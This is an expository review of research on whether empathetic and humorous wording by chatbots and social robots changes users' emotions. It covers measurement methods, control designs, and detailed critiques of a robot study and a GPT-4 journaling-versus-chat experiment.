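# Using empathetic and humorous language to evoke emotions in users of social agents: evidence and limits

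## What it means to evoke an emotion with words, and how a change is measured

A social agent is a computer system that converses with people in a socially expressive way, such as a chatbot, voice assistant, companion app or talking robot. Many of them offer sympathy to a user who reports a bad day, or joke with one who sounds flat, and a developer can ask for either with a line or two of instructions. Researchers' findings on whether this changes how the user feels depend heavily on what they count as an emotion, how they measure it and what they compare the agent with.

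The term "social agent" dates from the early years of the field. According to *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction*, Nagao and Takeuchi called a computer a social agent if it was social and autonomous, meaning that it could control itself and make its own decisions. Studies of wording rely more on the social part of this definition, since even a chatbot that follows a fixed script and decides very little can tell someone it is sorry.

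*There is no happiness in positive affect* uses "affect" to mean any state that feels good or bad, which includes both emotions and moods. In the psychologist James Russell's framework, which *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories* adopts, an emotion is a fairly short experience directed at something, such as anger at an examiner. A mood lasts longer and need not be about anything in particular. Both vary in valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and in arousal, from calm to energetic. Elation is pleasant and energetic, contentment is pleasant and calm, anger is unpleasant and energetic, and sadness is unpleasant and low in energy. Researchers who study conversations often settle for measuring momentary mood, by asking people just before or after the conversation to rate how they feel right now.

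To evoke, or elicit, an emotion is to cause a person to feel it. An agent can express happiness by writing "I'm so happy for you!", and software can recognise sadness by correctly labelling a message as sad, without evoking either emotion in the user.

### Empathetic and humorous wording

Empathetic language names, accepts or shares in the user's feelings, whether or not the speaker feels anything. In *Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health*, Qin, Nan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 31 experiments on health chatbots, 18 of which used empathetic replies of various kinds. Some chatbots opened by saying sorry, some acknowledged the user's situation, and others expressed an understanding of the feeling or emphasized that stress is normal.

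Validation, which is narrower, means telling a person that their feeling is understandable, without necessarily agreeing with what they believe. If someone fails a driving test and says the examiner was biased, an agent can tell them their disappointment makes sense without agreeing about the examiner.

Researchers usually classify humour using the four styles in the Humor Styles Questionnaire, which Martin and colleagues published in 2003. *No Laughing Matter* arranges these styles in a two-by-two grid, by whether the humour concerns oneself or others and whether it builds up or disparages. Affiliative humour amuses other people and brings them together. Self-enhancing humour is a way of coping, as when someone cheers themselves up by seeing the absurd side of a setback. Aggressive humour comes at another person's expense and self-defeating humour at one's own. *The Dark Side of Humor* sorts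 these two harmful styles by who benefits, treating aggressive humour as serving the self and self-defeating humour as serving the relationship.

The replies below are invented. Each answers a user who has just failed a driving test for the second time.

| Kind of language | Invented reply |
|---|---|
| Empathetic | "Oh no, not again. That must hurt after all those lessons." |
| Validating | "Anyone who had practised that hard would be upset." |
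| Affiliative humour | "Whoever invented parallel parking clearly owned a bus pass." |
| Self-enhancing humour | "I crashed twice this morning myself. I'm calling it a rest day." |
| Aggressive humour | "Twice? The kerb must be asking for police protection." |
| Self-defeating humour | "Don't ask me for tips. I have no arms and I'd still stall." |

The self-enhancing reply fits a machine least well, because no one has established that a machine has low spirits to joke its way out of. For that reason, Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Personality Model*, dropped the style from their scheme for describing chatbots and kept the other three. They also criticise earlier work for treating humour as a single ingredient. This criticism seems fair, because a study that averaged the kerb joke with the bus-pass joke would reveal little about either. There is little evidence in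 any case, since only three of the experiments that Qin and colleagues reviewed used humour at all, in the form of jokes, funny animated images or self-deprecation.

### Why people respond socially to machines

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues argued that "computers are social actors", meaning that people automatically apply to computers the social rules they apply to one another, without believing that the machine has feelings. This is the best-known reason to expect that a kind word from a machine can affect people's emotions even though they know that nobody is behind it.

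In their 1994 politeness experiment, a desktop computer presented a student with 20 facts about American culture, set a 12-question test and then marked it, praising its own teaching as it went. The student then rated the computer's performance. Students who gave their rating on the same computer scored it 5.6 on average, while those who used an identical one in the next room scored it 4.5, as if the first group were sparing the computer's feelings. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), other experiments in the programme found that people favoured a computer assigned to their own team and applied gender expectations to machines, even while denying that computers deserved social treatment. Reeves and Nass argued that the brain has no separate way of reacting to social cues from an object because, for almost all of human history, only living things behaved socially.

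That explanation implies that thirty years of familiarity should have changed nothing. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, reran the politeness experiment from the original scripts with 132 participants, compared with 20 in the two original groups. Both new groups rated the computer 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that people treat a technology as social while it is new to them and stop once it is ordinary, but concedes that there are other possible explanations. Participants used to networked devices may have assumed that the computer next door would pass on their answers, and so been polite in both rooms. Politeness is also only one of the social habits that researchers tested in the 1990s.

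The larger study deserves more weight as evidence about desktop computers, but it applies less well to present-day agents. In both studies, the experimenters made sure the computer never called itself "I" or used language suggesting a self or emotions, whereas a companion app does both constantly. *The User-In-Context Framework* also notes that the original work used single sessions with simple, fixed-rule machines that kept no memory of the user. In a later version of the theory, people apply habits learned from dealing with media rather than from dealing with other people. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* describes that revision and predicts, but does not show, that social responses will hold for language models because these are still new and give richer cues.

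The effects may be weakening over time even for chatbots. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-replication of a 2019 experiment on human-sounding chatbot wording, only partly confirmed the earlier findings and generally found smaller effects. Qin and colleagues found that the psychological benefit of socially skilled chatbots was smaller in more recently published studies. The studies they analyzed all appeared after 2019, so this trend covers only a few years.

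The classic experiments described here measured politeness, loyalty and stereotyping, not mood. They make it plausible that a machine's sympathy could change how someone feels, but other research has to show that it does.

### Rating, feeling and acting

After a conversation with an agent, a researcher can ask whether the user found the agent empathetic or funny, whether the user feels different, and whether the user then acts differently, such as by coming back the next day or following the agent's advice. Studies often merge the answers to these separate questions under a heading such as "user experience", and the first answer is the easiest to obtain.

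When people rate an agent, they judge its words, and they can do this even if the words don't change how they feel. Someone in mourning can find a condolence card thoughtful and still feel as bad as before. In three of the experiments that Qin and colleagues reviewed, participants only viewed a recorded conversation between a chatbot and someone else, but they could still say how supportive the chatbot was.

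In a small study with a talking robot, participants agreed more strongly that the robot was empathetic than that it had influenced their feelings. *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026) reports how 20 people scored statements from 1 to 5 after a short conversation. "Overall, Alexa is empathetic" averaged 4.0. "Alexa's attitude influenced my feelings" averaged 3.1, barely above the midpoint, and answers varied widely. After a second conversation, the averages were 3.9 and 3.5. Even the second statement does not measure a feeling, because it records users' beliefs about what caused their mood.

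Conversely, a clear difference in how people rate a partner need not come with an equally clear difference in how they feel. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, pooled 146 studies in which people dealt either with an agent or with a person who performed equally well. Participants rated the agents as less likeable and less competent, and behaved less generously towards them, for example by sharing less money in economic games. Yet their reported valence and arousal did not differ significantly between agents and people. For valence, the statistical evidence was too ambiguous to establish that there is no difference.

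Behavior is even harder to change. Qin and colleagues combined 25 experiments, with 4,525 participants, that compared a chatbot with stronger social skills to the same chatbot with weaker ones or none. They expressed each effect as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. Stronger social skills improved evaluations of the chatbot by 0.45 and psychological outcomes by 0.49. The effects on use of the chatbot (0.11) and health outcomes (0.18) were smaller, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

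Those numbers separate acting from rating and feeling, but they do not cleanly separate rating from feeling, because the "psychological outcomes" included the sense of being supported as well as positive and negative emotion. They also do not isolate the effect of empathy, because the chatbots in the pooled experiments also made small talk, talked about themselves and explained their advice. The health figure comes from three studies, and Qin and colleagues judged 11 of the 25 experiments to be at high risk of bias.

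### How researchers measure a feeling

The simplest instrument is a single question, such as "How happy are you right now?", with a slider from 0 to 100. It takes seconds to answer, so researchers can repeat it often without tiring participants. But they cannot distinguish amusement from relief with a single number, and jokes and comforting sentences are presumably meant to evoke different emotions.

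Users mark a point on a valence-arousal grid, a square with pleasantness along one axis and energy along the other. Dragut and colleagues used one before and after each conversation. The grid distinguishes a calmed user from an excited one, but anger and fear fall in much the same corner. Argasiński (2026), in *The Machine Can Say It but Cannot Hear It*, put 20 volunteers through six distressing scripted events in virtual reality, including an explosion and a victim's miscarriage. Every event lowered valence sharply and none changed self-reported arousal, so the events would have looked much alike on a grid. Separate ratings of six emotions distinguished them, with the explosion evoking mostly fear and the miscarriage sadness and guilt.

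PANAS, the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, is a list of twenty adjectives that people rate for how well each describes them. Ten adjectives yield a positive score and ten a negative one. These names can mislead because, as *There is no happiness in positive affect* explains, "positive affect" in this tradition means a blend of pleasantness and high energy, ranging from sluggishness to excitement. Calm belongs at the low end of the *negative* scale. An agent that soothes an agitated user may therefore lower the negative score without changing the positive one, and a researcher who reports only the positive score will conclude that nothing happened.

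All of these instruments rely on self-report, which makes them vulnerable to demand effects. McDuff and Czerwinski, in *Designing Emotionally Sentient Agents*, define these as changes in behaviour that result from cues about what behaviour is appropriate. A participant who receives a mood questionnaire just after hearing a robot being sympathetic can guess what the researchers hope to find. Dragut and colleagues asked users after each conversation which emotion the agent had been trying to evoke and which one they had actually felt. Answering the first question makes it easy to guess the hoped-for answer to the second. The politeness experiment suggests that users may also flatter the agent when it asks the questions itself.

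Measures that don't rely on self-report also have problems. Software can score the sentiment of what users type or say, but it easily confuses the emotions they describe with the ones they feel. Dragut and colleagues saw this when users who felt at ease recalled an old fright or used words like "disgust" about the past. Software can also classify facial expressions on camera, but people concentrating on a conversation with a machine tend to look stern, and in the same study many contented users were misclassified as disgusted or angry.

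Sensors on the skin and chest measure sweating and heart rhythm, which people cannot easily fake, but these signals are a poor guide to how pleasant a feeling is. In Argasiński's experiment, felt valence fell by 1.1 to 1.7 standard deviations, a very large drop, yet the bodily signals changed only for the most startling events, not for those participants experienced as most powerful. The sensors were inexpensive and the sample was small, but the stimuli were immersive disasters. If even a staged miscarriage hardly changes these signals, a well-chosen sentence from a chatbot is unlikely to change them.

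### Four comparisons

Even a perfect measure of mood can show only that mood changed. To attribute the change to the agent's wording, researchers need a comparison, and each of the four common types tests something different.

The simplest way to measure a change in emotion is a before-and-after comparison, in which researchers ask people how they feel, let them talk to the agent, and ask again. Dragut and colleagues did this without a neutral agent for comparison. This design can show that people left in a better mood than they arrived in, but not why. People who sign up on a bad day tend to drift back towards their usual mood whatever they do in the meantime, and a pleasant topic or a few minutes' rest might account for any remaining improvement.

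A second design has one group describe its troubles to the agent and another write about theirs on a blank page for the same length of time. Putting a worry into words may bring some relief by itself, so the benefit of the agent's replies is the difference in relief between the two groups. That benefit could come from the empathy in the replies, or equally from their advice or novelty.

To isolate the wording, researchers need a neutral control: a group that talks to the same agent about the same things without the empathetic or humorous language. Take an invented example with mood on a scale from 0 to 100. Chance decides who talks to which agent. Mood rises from 40 to 52 in the group with the empathetic agent and from 40 to 49 in the group with the neutral one. The effect of the wording is the difference between the two changes:

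(52 − 40) − (49 − 40) = 12 − 9 = 3 points.

The before-and-after design would have credited the empathetic agent with all 12 points. Nine of them would have come anyway.

Small remainders like this are hard to detect. Suppose individual changes in mood have a standard deviation of 20 points, another invented figure. The 3 points then amount to 0.15 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, while a study of 20 people would have almost no chance.

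The result also depends on how neutral the neutral agent is. If its replies are so curt that they annoy people, the gap widens even though the empathetic agent has done no more good. Dregger and colleagues included two baselines in their humour experiment, a language model with no personality instructions and one told to be serious. These differ because a model without instructions keeps whatever friendliness its developers trained into it. They measured social presence, enjoyment of the interaction and satisfaction, so the design isolates the effect of humour on how people experience the chatbot but does not measure their mood afterwards.

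The last comparison is between an agent and a person. It tests whether an agent can stand in for human company, but equal results don't show whether either one helped the user. The two may also differ in more than their words. Zhou and colleagues found that people liked agents less than human partners when the two looked different, but not significantly less when they looked alike. Labels can also affect the result. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, gave 492 people replies written by a person or by a language model. The model's replies created more closeness only when they were labeled as human. A fair comparison therefore has to vary who wrote the reply separately from who the user thinks wrote it.

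## An agent instructed to evoke chosen emotions: wording and results

Dragut and colleagues told their agent which emotion to evoke in each conversation, whereas researchers in most experiments on wording ask an agent to be warmer or funnier in general. Their study is therefore a fairly direct test of whether a few lines of instructions can determine what a user feels. Twenty people aged 22 to 90 each talked twice, in a laboratory, with a Sanbot Elf, a wheeled service robot that the questionnaires call "Alexa". A language model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family wrote the robot's lines.

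The researchers' prompt assigned the model a role (usually a friend, sometimes a psychologist), a topic such as animals or nature, and a target emotion. The model had at most five exchanges to evoke the emotion and was not allowed to name it. The ban makes sense in an experiment, because naming the emotion would show participants which questionnaire answer the researchers were hoping for. Outside the laboratory, hiding the aim from users becomes an ethical problem.

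The robot also raised subjects itself instead of waiting for a question. In one conversation it began with an invented story about looking through old photographs with its sister and finding one of the two of them dressed as superheroes. It then asked whether the user had any family photos that brought back fun memories. The user remembered a trip to a theme park, and when the robot asked for more, she told it how great the roller coasters had been. Any happiness she felt may have come as much from remembering the trip as from the robot's phrasing.

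### The wording for each emotion

After the conversations, Dragut and colleagues read the transcripts and described how the model had written for each target.

| Target | What the agent did | Example from the transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | Used interjections and told funny or happy anecdotes | "Haha, that sounds like a lot of fun!" |
| Sadness | Validated the user's feelings and offered company in them | "I understand, taking time to reflect is important." |
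| Anger | Named the external cause of the frustration | "That's really disappointing to hear." |
| Fear | Escalated the danger in the user's story | "It must have been terrifying to hear that sound." |
| Disgust | Brought up unpleasant examples | "Some species of insects feed on carrion." |
| Surprise | Asked open questions and dwelt on the unexpected | "Sometimes surprises are not exactly what we expect." |

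Much of this language responds to an emotion the user has already brought up. One user told the robot that university life was over and that this made them nostalgic, and the robot replied that nostalgia was normal. People usually say such things to comfort someone, so it is odd that validation is listed as a way of evoking sadness. The reply may have deepened the feeling, eased it or had no effect. The fear conversations are similarly ambiguous. The robot told a user who had run from danger that they were lucky to have escaped unscathed, which could just as easily produce relief as fear.

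To evoke disgust, the agent more often had to supply the unpleasant material itself, and users did not all find the same things disgusting. One user replied that they loved insects and collected them.

### What the users reported

Before the first conversation, nine users described themselves as calm, seven as attentive, three as neutral and one as surprised. Nobody reported happiness, sadness, anger, fear or disgust.

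In the first round, the agent tried to evoke surprise in seven conversations, disgust in five, anger in three, sadness and happiness in two each, and fear in one. The results were scattered. According to the study's text, five users were attentive afterward, three were sad and three were calm. The rest can be worked out from the combined totals for both rounds, once a discrepancy in the number of calm users is resolved. The text gives three after the first round and four after the second, seven in total, but the chart of self-reports shows nine.

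The chart is probably right. The study's face-reading software could recognise only six emotions, and Dragut and colleagues scored it only on the cases where users had reported one of those six. It was correct in 23.8 per cent of them. If nine of the 40 self-reports were calm, eight attentive and two neutral, 21 cases remain, and 5 out of 21 is 23.8 per cent. With only seven calm reports there would be 23 cases, and no whole number of correct answers out of 23 gives that percentage. The first round therefore seems to have ended like this:

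| Emotion | Conversations that aimed at it | Users who reported it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise, anger or fear | 11 | 3 |
| Disgust | 5 | 1 |
| Sadness | 2 | 3 |
| Happiness | 2 | 2 |
| Calmness, attention or neutral | 0 | 11 |

The agent evoked the intended emotion in at most eight of the 20 conversations. This figure assumes that every user who reported a targeted emotion had talked to an agent that was trying to evoke it. Eleven users finished calm, attentive or neutral, and 19 of the 20 had started in much the same state. The agent tried to evoke disgust five times, and one user ended up disgusted.

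In the second round, the agent aimed at happiness with everyone, on topics that the study lists only as "random". Twelve users then reported happiness, four calmness, three attention and one a neutral state. Twelve out of 20 is 60 per cent, but a sample this small leaves a lot of room around that figure. Wilson's method, which suits small samples, gives a 95 per cent interval of

(0.6 + 0.096 ± 1.96 × √(0.012 + 0.0024)) ÷ 1.192 = 0.584 ± 0.197,

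or about 39 to 78 per cent. The same procedure might make a minority of similar people happy, or nearly four in five.

Chance is still a poor explanation for the rise from two happy users after the first round to 12 after the second. The least favourable case for the agent is that both of the users who were happy earlier lost the feeling and 12 others gained it. Even then, an exact test shows that if the rounds were equivalent, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 0.013. Something about the second round made people more likely to say they were happy.

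### Whether the wording was responsible

Dragut and colleagues conclude that such agents "can effectively elicit specific emotions" by adapting the theme of the conversation and using structured wording, such as empathetic or humorous language. The first round is evidence against "specific", because few users reported surprise, anger, fear or disgust. The second round fits the claim better, but it can't show what the wording contributed, because the target emotion, the topics and the users' familiarity with the robot all changed between rounds. There was also no neutral control, so we don't know how many of the 20 users would have called themselves happy after a second chat with a robot that used neutral language.

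The users' other ratings suggest that the topics mattered. On scales from 1 to 5, liking for the topic rose from 3.8 in the first round to 4.2 in the second, and agreement that the robot talked about irrelevant things fell from 2.7 to 2.0. Users' satisfaction during the conversation hardly changed, from 4.2 to 4.1, which is strange if one round had successfully spread disgust and anger and the other happiness. Energy stayed slightly on the relaxed side, at 2.6 and then 2.5, so the happiness users reported was apparently not the excited kind that "Haha!" seems designed to produce.

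Dragut and colleagues write that the emotions depended heavily on the themes. Joy came from pets and parties, sadness from environmental damage, anger from society's failure to address that damage, disgust from decomposing carcasses, and fear from dangerous wild animals. Skilled writing might strengthen these effects, but the themes would presumably produce some of them in any wording.

An experiment with human pairs supports that suspicion. Marx, Sachs and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, had 104 people tell their partners about recent experiences that had made them angry, happy or sad, with the experimenters choosing the emotion. Listeners then reported feeling more of the emotion the stories were about. An agent that steers a user towards a happy memory may be relying on the same process, and its exclamations may add little or nothing.

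Dragut and colleagues could have tested this with a second robot that asked the same questions about the user's dog without exclaiming "How great!", but they only described the wording afterwards. Other researchers have run controlled tests of this kind on empathetic and on humorous wording.

A robot study can easily include such a control. Rossi, Rossi and Sangiovanni (2023), in *Towards the Evaluation of the Role of Embodiment in Emotions Elicitation*, showed 30 people short film clips on the tablet of a Pepper robot. In random order, the robot stood still, made gestures that matched the mood of the clip, or made gestures that contradicted it. Because the clips had an emotional effect of their own, the motionless robot served as a baseline for measuring what the gestures added. The initial results showed a change in valence and a drop in arousal. The study tested gestures, not words, and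 its measure of emotion was weaker than its design. The researchers used software to infer people's emotions from their faces, heartbeats and skin, and for each signal the software was right about three-quarters of the time or less on its test data.

Another check on the claim is whether users could tell which emotion the robot was trying to evoke. Dragut and colleagues found that users mistook attempts to evoke happiness for attempts to evoke fear four times, disgust four times and surprise twice. They also mistook intended disgust for calmness twice and intended fear for surprise twice. The last figure conflicts with the rest of the study, in which only one conversation aimed at fear, so these counts should be treated with some caution.

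If the list is roughly right, ten of the 22 conversations aimed at happiness came across as something else. That leaves ten to 12 users in the second round who could have recognised the aim, while 12 reported happiness. The published counts don't show whether these were the same people. If they were, demand effects could account for some of the happiness. If they mostly weren't, the robot cheered people up without their noticing that it was trying, which would be much better evidence for the claim.

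Dragut and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small, that they tested people in a controlled laboratory and that the agent's behaviour depended on the particular prompts. They plan larger and more varied samples, repeated conversations and tests in people's homes.

### Reading the user's face

The study also tested whether software could detect what users were feeling, which an agent would need to know to adjust its approach. One program classified users' facial expressions on camera. The researchers also gave the language model the conversation and asked it to name the most notable emotion in the user's replies.

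The face reader was right in only 5 of 21 cases, with a 95 per cent interval of about 11 to 45 per cent. Random guessing among six emotions would be right 16.7 per cent of the time, so the face reader may have been no better than guessing. Its mistakes tended towards disgust and anger. It labelled 14 of the 40 expressions as disgust and 11 as anger, and it labelled five of the eight users who said they were attentive as disgusted.

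Dragut and colleagues attribute this to a "poker face" effect, in which people who talk to a machine treat the conversation as a test or find it unnatural, and so furrow their brows or keep their faces still even when they feel comfortable. They concede that the laboratory setting probably made this worse. According to an earlier paper, *Exploring Emotion Expression Recognition* (2023), people tend to react less intensely to conversational machines than to other people, and so show more neutral expressions.

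But people do not always look stern when they talk to robots. In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026), software detected a happy expression at the start of the conversation in 21 cases with a robot and 22 with an unfamiliar person. Feelings can also fail to show on people's faces when they talk to each other. When Marx and colleagues' participants talked to each other on video, they reported anger and sadness that automated coding of their expressions seldom detected. It detected joy more often.

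The software also contributed to the poker-face result. It read faces with a neural network called SilNet. *Unveiling the Human-like Similarities of Automatic Facial Expression Recognition* (Gaya-Morey, Ramis-Guarinos and colleagues, 2024) describes how SilNet was trained alongside 11 other networks. All but one of the 12 scored between 80 and 84 per cent on test images from the same collections as the training images, mostly of people posing an expression. The networks could only classify a face as showing anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise. Without a "neutral" category, a network has to assign a resting face to one of these six, and a concentrating face with lowered brows looks more like anger than like joy. That restriction would produce much of the poker-face result even if the users had looked quite ordinary.

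Speech makes the problem worse. Gaya-Morey and colleagues found that all 12 networks relied on the mouth, and talking continually changes its shape for reasons unrelated to emotion.

Age is another possible explanation, since some users were as old as 90. One of the image collections used to train SilNet covers people aged 18 to 30, and another covers people aged 21 to 66. Wang (2026), in *Faces or Models?*, tested five other networks on 2,052 posed photographs and found that each was 12 to 15 percentage points less accurate on people aged 69 to 80 than on those aged 19 to 31. Human raters were also less accurate on the older faces, but by only 8.6 points. Networks trained on one popular collection classified older people's neutral faces as sad or angry 62 per cent of the time, even though "neutral" was an option. Wang did not test SilNet, and Dragut and colleagues do not break down their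 errors by age, so it is unclear how many of the supposed poker faces were expressions that SilNet misread because of the user's age.

Better networks could fix some of these faults, but they could not strengthen the connection between what people feel and what their faces do, which *Faking It Isn't Making It* describes as weak and variable. The best evidence on the other side comes from *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, an experiment in which researchers collected 45,231 facial reactions to evocative videos. Expressions predicted at least 12 of the 21 kinds of feeling that viewers reported. This suggests that faces do carry information, at least when people watch something chosen to provoke them, but it falls well short of showing that one person's face can be read correctly during a polite chat about pets.

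Another problem is that developers usually train and test emotion-reading software on observers' labels, because few data sets include the person's own account. The software can therefore learn to match observers' judgments and still be wrong about what the user feels. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), an image-interpreting model's descriptions of people working with a robot had an average similarity of 0.860 to human observers' descriptions. In a second study, the average similarity to the people's own reports was only 0.693, although some of that drop may come from participants misremembering how they had felt. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) reports a similar drop in performance across several data sets when models trained on observers' labels were used to predict self-reports.

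### Reading the user's words

The language model matched the users' self-reports in 18 of 40 cases (45 per cent). This figure is not directly comparable with the face reader's 23.8 per cent, because it covers every conversation, including those after which users felt calm or attentive. On the 21 cases used to score the face reader, the language model appears to have been right 15 times. It identified 12 of 14 happy users, two of three sad ones and the only disgusted one. It identified hardly any of the calm or attentive users.

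Dragut and colleagues recommend that designers give words more weight than faces, but text did only slightly better than a much cruder method. A program that always answered "happiness" would have been right in 14 of the 40 cases, or 35 per cent, and in 14 of those 21. Half the conversations were also attempts to make people happy, so the transcript was a strong clue to the answer. A better test would use conversations in which the emotion the agent was trying to evoke often differed from what the user felt.

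The language model's typical mistake was to assume that users currently felt the emotions described in their stories, which Dragut and colleagues call the lexical fallacy. One user described being scared until they saw that someone was all right, then finding the episode a little funny. Focusing on the word "scared" would capture only part of the story and misidentify the user's mood when telling it.

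Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, found the same kind of error outside robotics. They asked 123 people to label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts, then had strangers and five language models guess the labels. Some participants marked a post as neutral despite its obviously emotional language. On the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed emotions and false alarms, the models averaged 0.40. Strangers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer averaged 0.32, and other strangers 0.28. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better, but part of the difficulty would remain for any reader, because a post that says only "I got a cup of coffee" can go with many moods and the writer may be the only person who knows which.

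Language models seem to be particularly weak at recognizing pleasant feelings. In *CAREBench* (2026), they identified people's negative emotions about as well as human observers or better, but they were worse at identifying positive ones and often missed hope and gratitude. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), which tested models on emotions people had disclosed in Reddit posts, found that they overused common labels such as "anxious" and "frustrated". An agent with these weaknesses would tend to overlook contentment, as Dragut and colleagues' language model did.

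### Jokes and sympathy for the wrong feeling

An agent has to know roughly how someone feels before it can choose a suitable joke or kind word. If the robot had acted on its face reader, it would have treated most of the attentive users as disgusted. The natural responses would be to apologise, change the subject or try to lighten the mood, any of which would interrupt someone who was quietly interested. If it had acted on the text analysis, it might have commiserated over a fright that the user now tells as a funny story. Better wording would not help in either case, because the agent would be responding to an emotion the user didn't have.

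Dragut and colleagues found that when the robot's jokes felt forced, or when it failed to steer a frustrated user towards something more constructive, people began to answer "yes" or "no", said they didn't know what to say, or abruptly changed the subject. The researchers took this as a sign that the users found the interaction artificial, and they relate it to reactance, people's tendency to resist when they feel pushed. They report that this happened only occasionally. They did not test whether the robot had misread the user's emotion first, so poor jokes may explain some of these cases.

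The robot also might not detect that users were no longer following the conversation. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) describes a system built to recognise from users' faces that a robot had caused a misunderstanding, and reports clear difficulties in applying facial expression recognition to such conversations. A short answer is easier to detect than a puzzled face, but it could also come from someone who never says much.

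Dragut and colleagues suggest switching to more empathetic or humorous prompts to re-engage a user whose answers have become short. This is strange, because forced jokes were among the things that put people off. They are more convincing when they propose that the agent ask a question, such as "How are you finding this conversation?", if a user looks serious but sounds cheerful. But that question encourages polite answers, because it asks users to judge the robot while talking to it. "How do you feel about that trip now?" would be harder to answer with a compliment, and it would help distinguish fear the user felt then from fear they feel now.

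## Empathetic language and the user's mood after a conversation

*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) had a comparison group, unlike the study by Dragut and colleagues. The researchers asked 334 people in the United States to talk to a chatbot about emotional topics and 193 others to write about the same topics alone. People were happier after talking to the chatbot than after writing, especially when the topic was painful. It is less clear whether empathetic language was the reason, and experiments that vary the wording have so far found little benefit to mood.

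### Chatting compared with journaling

The chatbot ran on GPT-4. A hidden instruction told it to be "an empathic and therapeutic chatbot" and to help users explore their emotions more deeply. It included the line "Empathy is your guiding principle." Each person in the chatbot group had three conversations of four to six minutes on randomly chosen topics. The other group wrote journal entries, spending about a minute on each topic. Both groups covered the same twelve topics, which ranged from gratitude and a perfect day to guilt, depression and hurt feelings. After each conversation or journal entry, people rated how happy they felt at that moment, from 0 (very unhappy) to 100 (very happy).

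Average happiness was higher after chatting (t(399) = 5.32), by what works out at nearly half a standard deviation. Taken one at a time, nine of the twelve topics showed a significant advantage. The advantage also grew as the topics became more painful. Heffner and colleagues ranked the topics from 1 (gratitude), which left journal writers happiest, to 12 (hurt feelings), which left them least happy. In their model that allows for gender, age, education and symptoms of depression, the advantage of chatting in points of happiness is

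−2.09 + 1.69 × rank.

Chatting about gratitude rather than writing about it changes the predicted mood score by −0.4 points, which is effectively nothing. For hurt feelings, the change is 18.2 points. A woman of average age, education and depression score would score about 42 after writing about hurt feelings, in the unhappy half of the scale, and about 60 after chatting about them, in the happy half. Part of the pattern may arise because people who already feel good have less room to improve.

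The researchers recruited the two groups as separate samples. The journal writers averaged 37 years old and 62 per cent were women, compared with 45 years and 43 per cent in the chatbot group. The statistical adjustment deals with those differences, but the exclusions are more worrying. Heffner and colleagues dropped 48 of the 382 people who started in the chatbot group, because they had not finished all three conversations or had given the same happiness rating every time. They dropped only seven of 200 journal writers. Technical faults explain some of the unfinished conversations, but anyone who gave up because the chatbot annoyed them would also be missing from the results.

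The best evidence that the groups were comparable is that users' first messages, which they wrote before seeing anything from the chatbot, closely resembled the journal entries in length, emotional tone and content. This does not show that the groups were equally happy at the start. People rated their happiness only after each conversation or entry, so the study compares levels of happiness, not changes in it.

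### A tone more cheerful than the user's

Heffner and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-4 rate the emotional tone, or sentiment, of everything that users and the chatbot wrote, from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The chatbot mirrored its users. It wrote more cheerfully to cheerful people and more sombrely to sad ones, but it was more positive than the user in 90 per cent of cases. The line that best fits the conversations is

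chatbot's tone = 3.90 + 0.59 × user's tone.

A user with an average tone of 2 would therefore get replies with a tone of about 5.1, and a user at 8 would get replies at about 8.6. Only a user above 9.5 would write in a more cheerful tone than the chatbot's replies.

Users then moved towards the chatbot's tone. On negative topics, the tone of users' messages rose by 0.94 points with each exchange, and the chatbot's rose by 0.82. The average conversation had nearly four exchanges. To see who was influencing whom, Heffner and colleagues tested how well each side's tone predicted the tone of the other's next message. The chatbot's last message predicted the user's next one better than the user's own last message did (coefficients of 0.35 and 0.21). It accounted for 46 per cent of the explained variation in users' tone on positive topics and 69 per cent on negative ones.

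Some of this drift would probably have happened with any partner, even though it looks like emotional influence. Conversations that start at an extreme tend to move towards the middle. The opening question on depression asks people to describe a time when they felt very low, so their first answers are about as bleak as they will get. On positive topics, users' tone fell by 0.37 points per exchange while the chatbot's stayed level. The chatbot may also have picked up early signs that a story was about to improve, in which case its optimistic tone would predict the user's next message without having caused it.

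In *Neutral by Default?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 50 volunteers to play a conversational agent and reply aloud to a distressed speaker. Software classified most of the replies as neutral or mildly positive. The women more often matched the speaker's sadness and then added something lighter, while most of the men stayed neutral. Ma and colleagues recommend a neutral first reply as a safe default, but they did not test which kind of reply made people feel better.

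### Sentiment prediction errors

Heffner and colleagues also tried to explain why users whose tone improved ended up happier. They drew on decision-making research, in which people's happiness from minute to minute depends on reward prediction errors, the differences between what they get and what they expected. For example, someone who wins five dollars is pleased if they expected nothing but disappointed if they expected ten.

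A sentiment prediction error (sPE) applies this to emotional tone. It is the tone of a message that the user writes, minus the tone that the user expected. The model adds up these errors and gives each its own weight, β:

Happiness ~ β₁ × sPE₁ + β₂ × sPE₂ + … + βₙ × sPEₙ

Asking users what tone they expected would have interrupted the conversation, so the researchers assumed that users expected a neutral tone in the first message (5, the midpoint of the scale) and the first message's tone in every later one. They also averaged the errors for the messages between the first and last, so that long conversations would not count for more than short ones. This left three weights: 2.20 for the first message, 0.55 for the middle ones and 0.97 for the last. The middle weight was not statistically significant.

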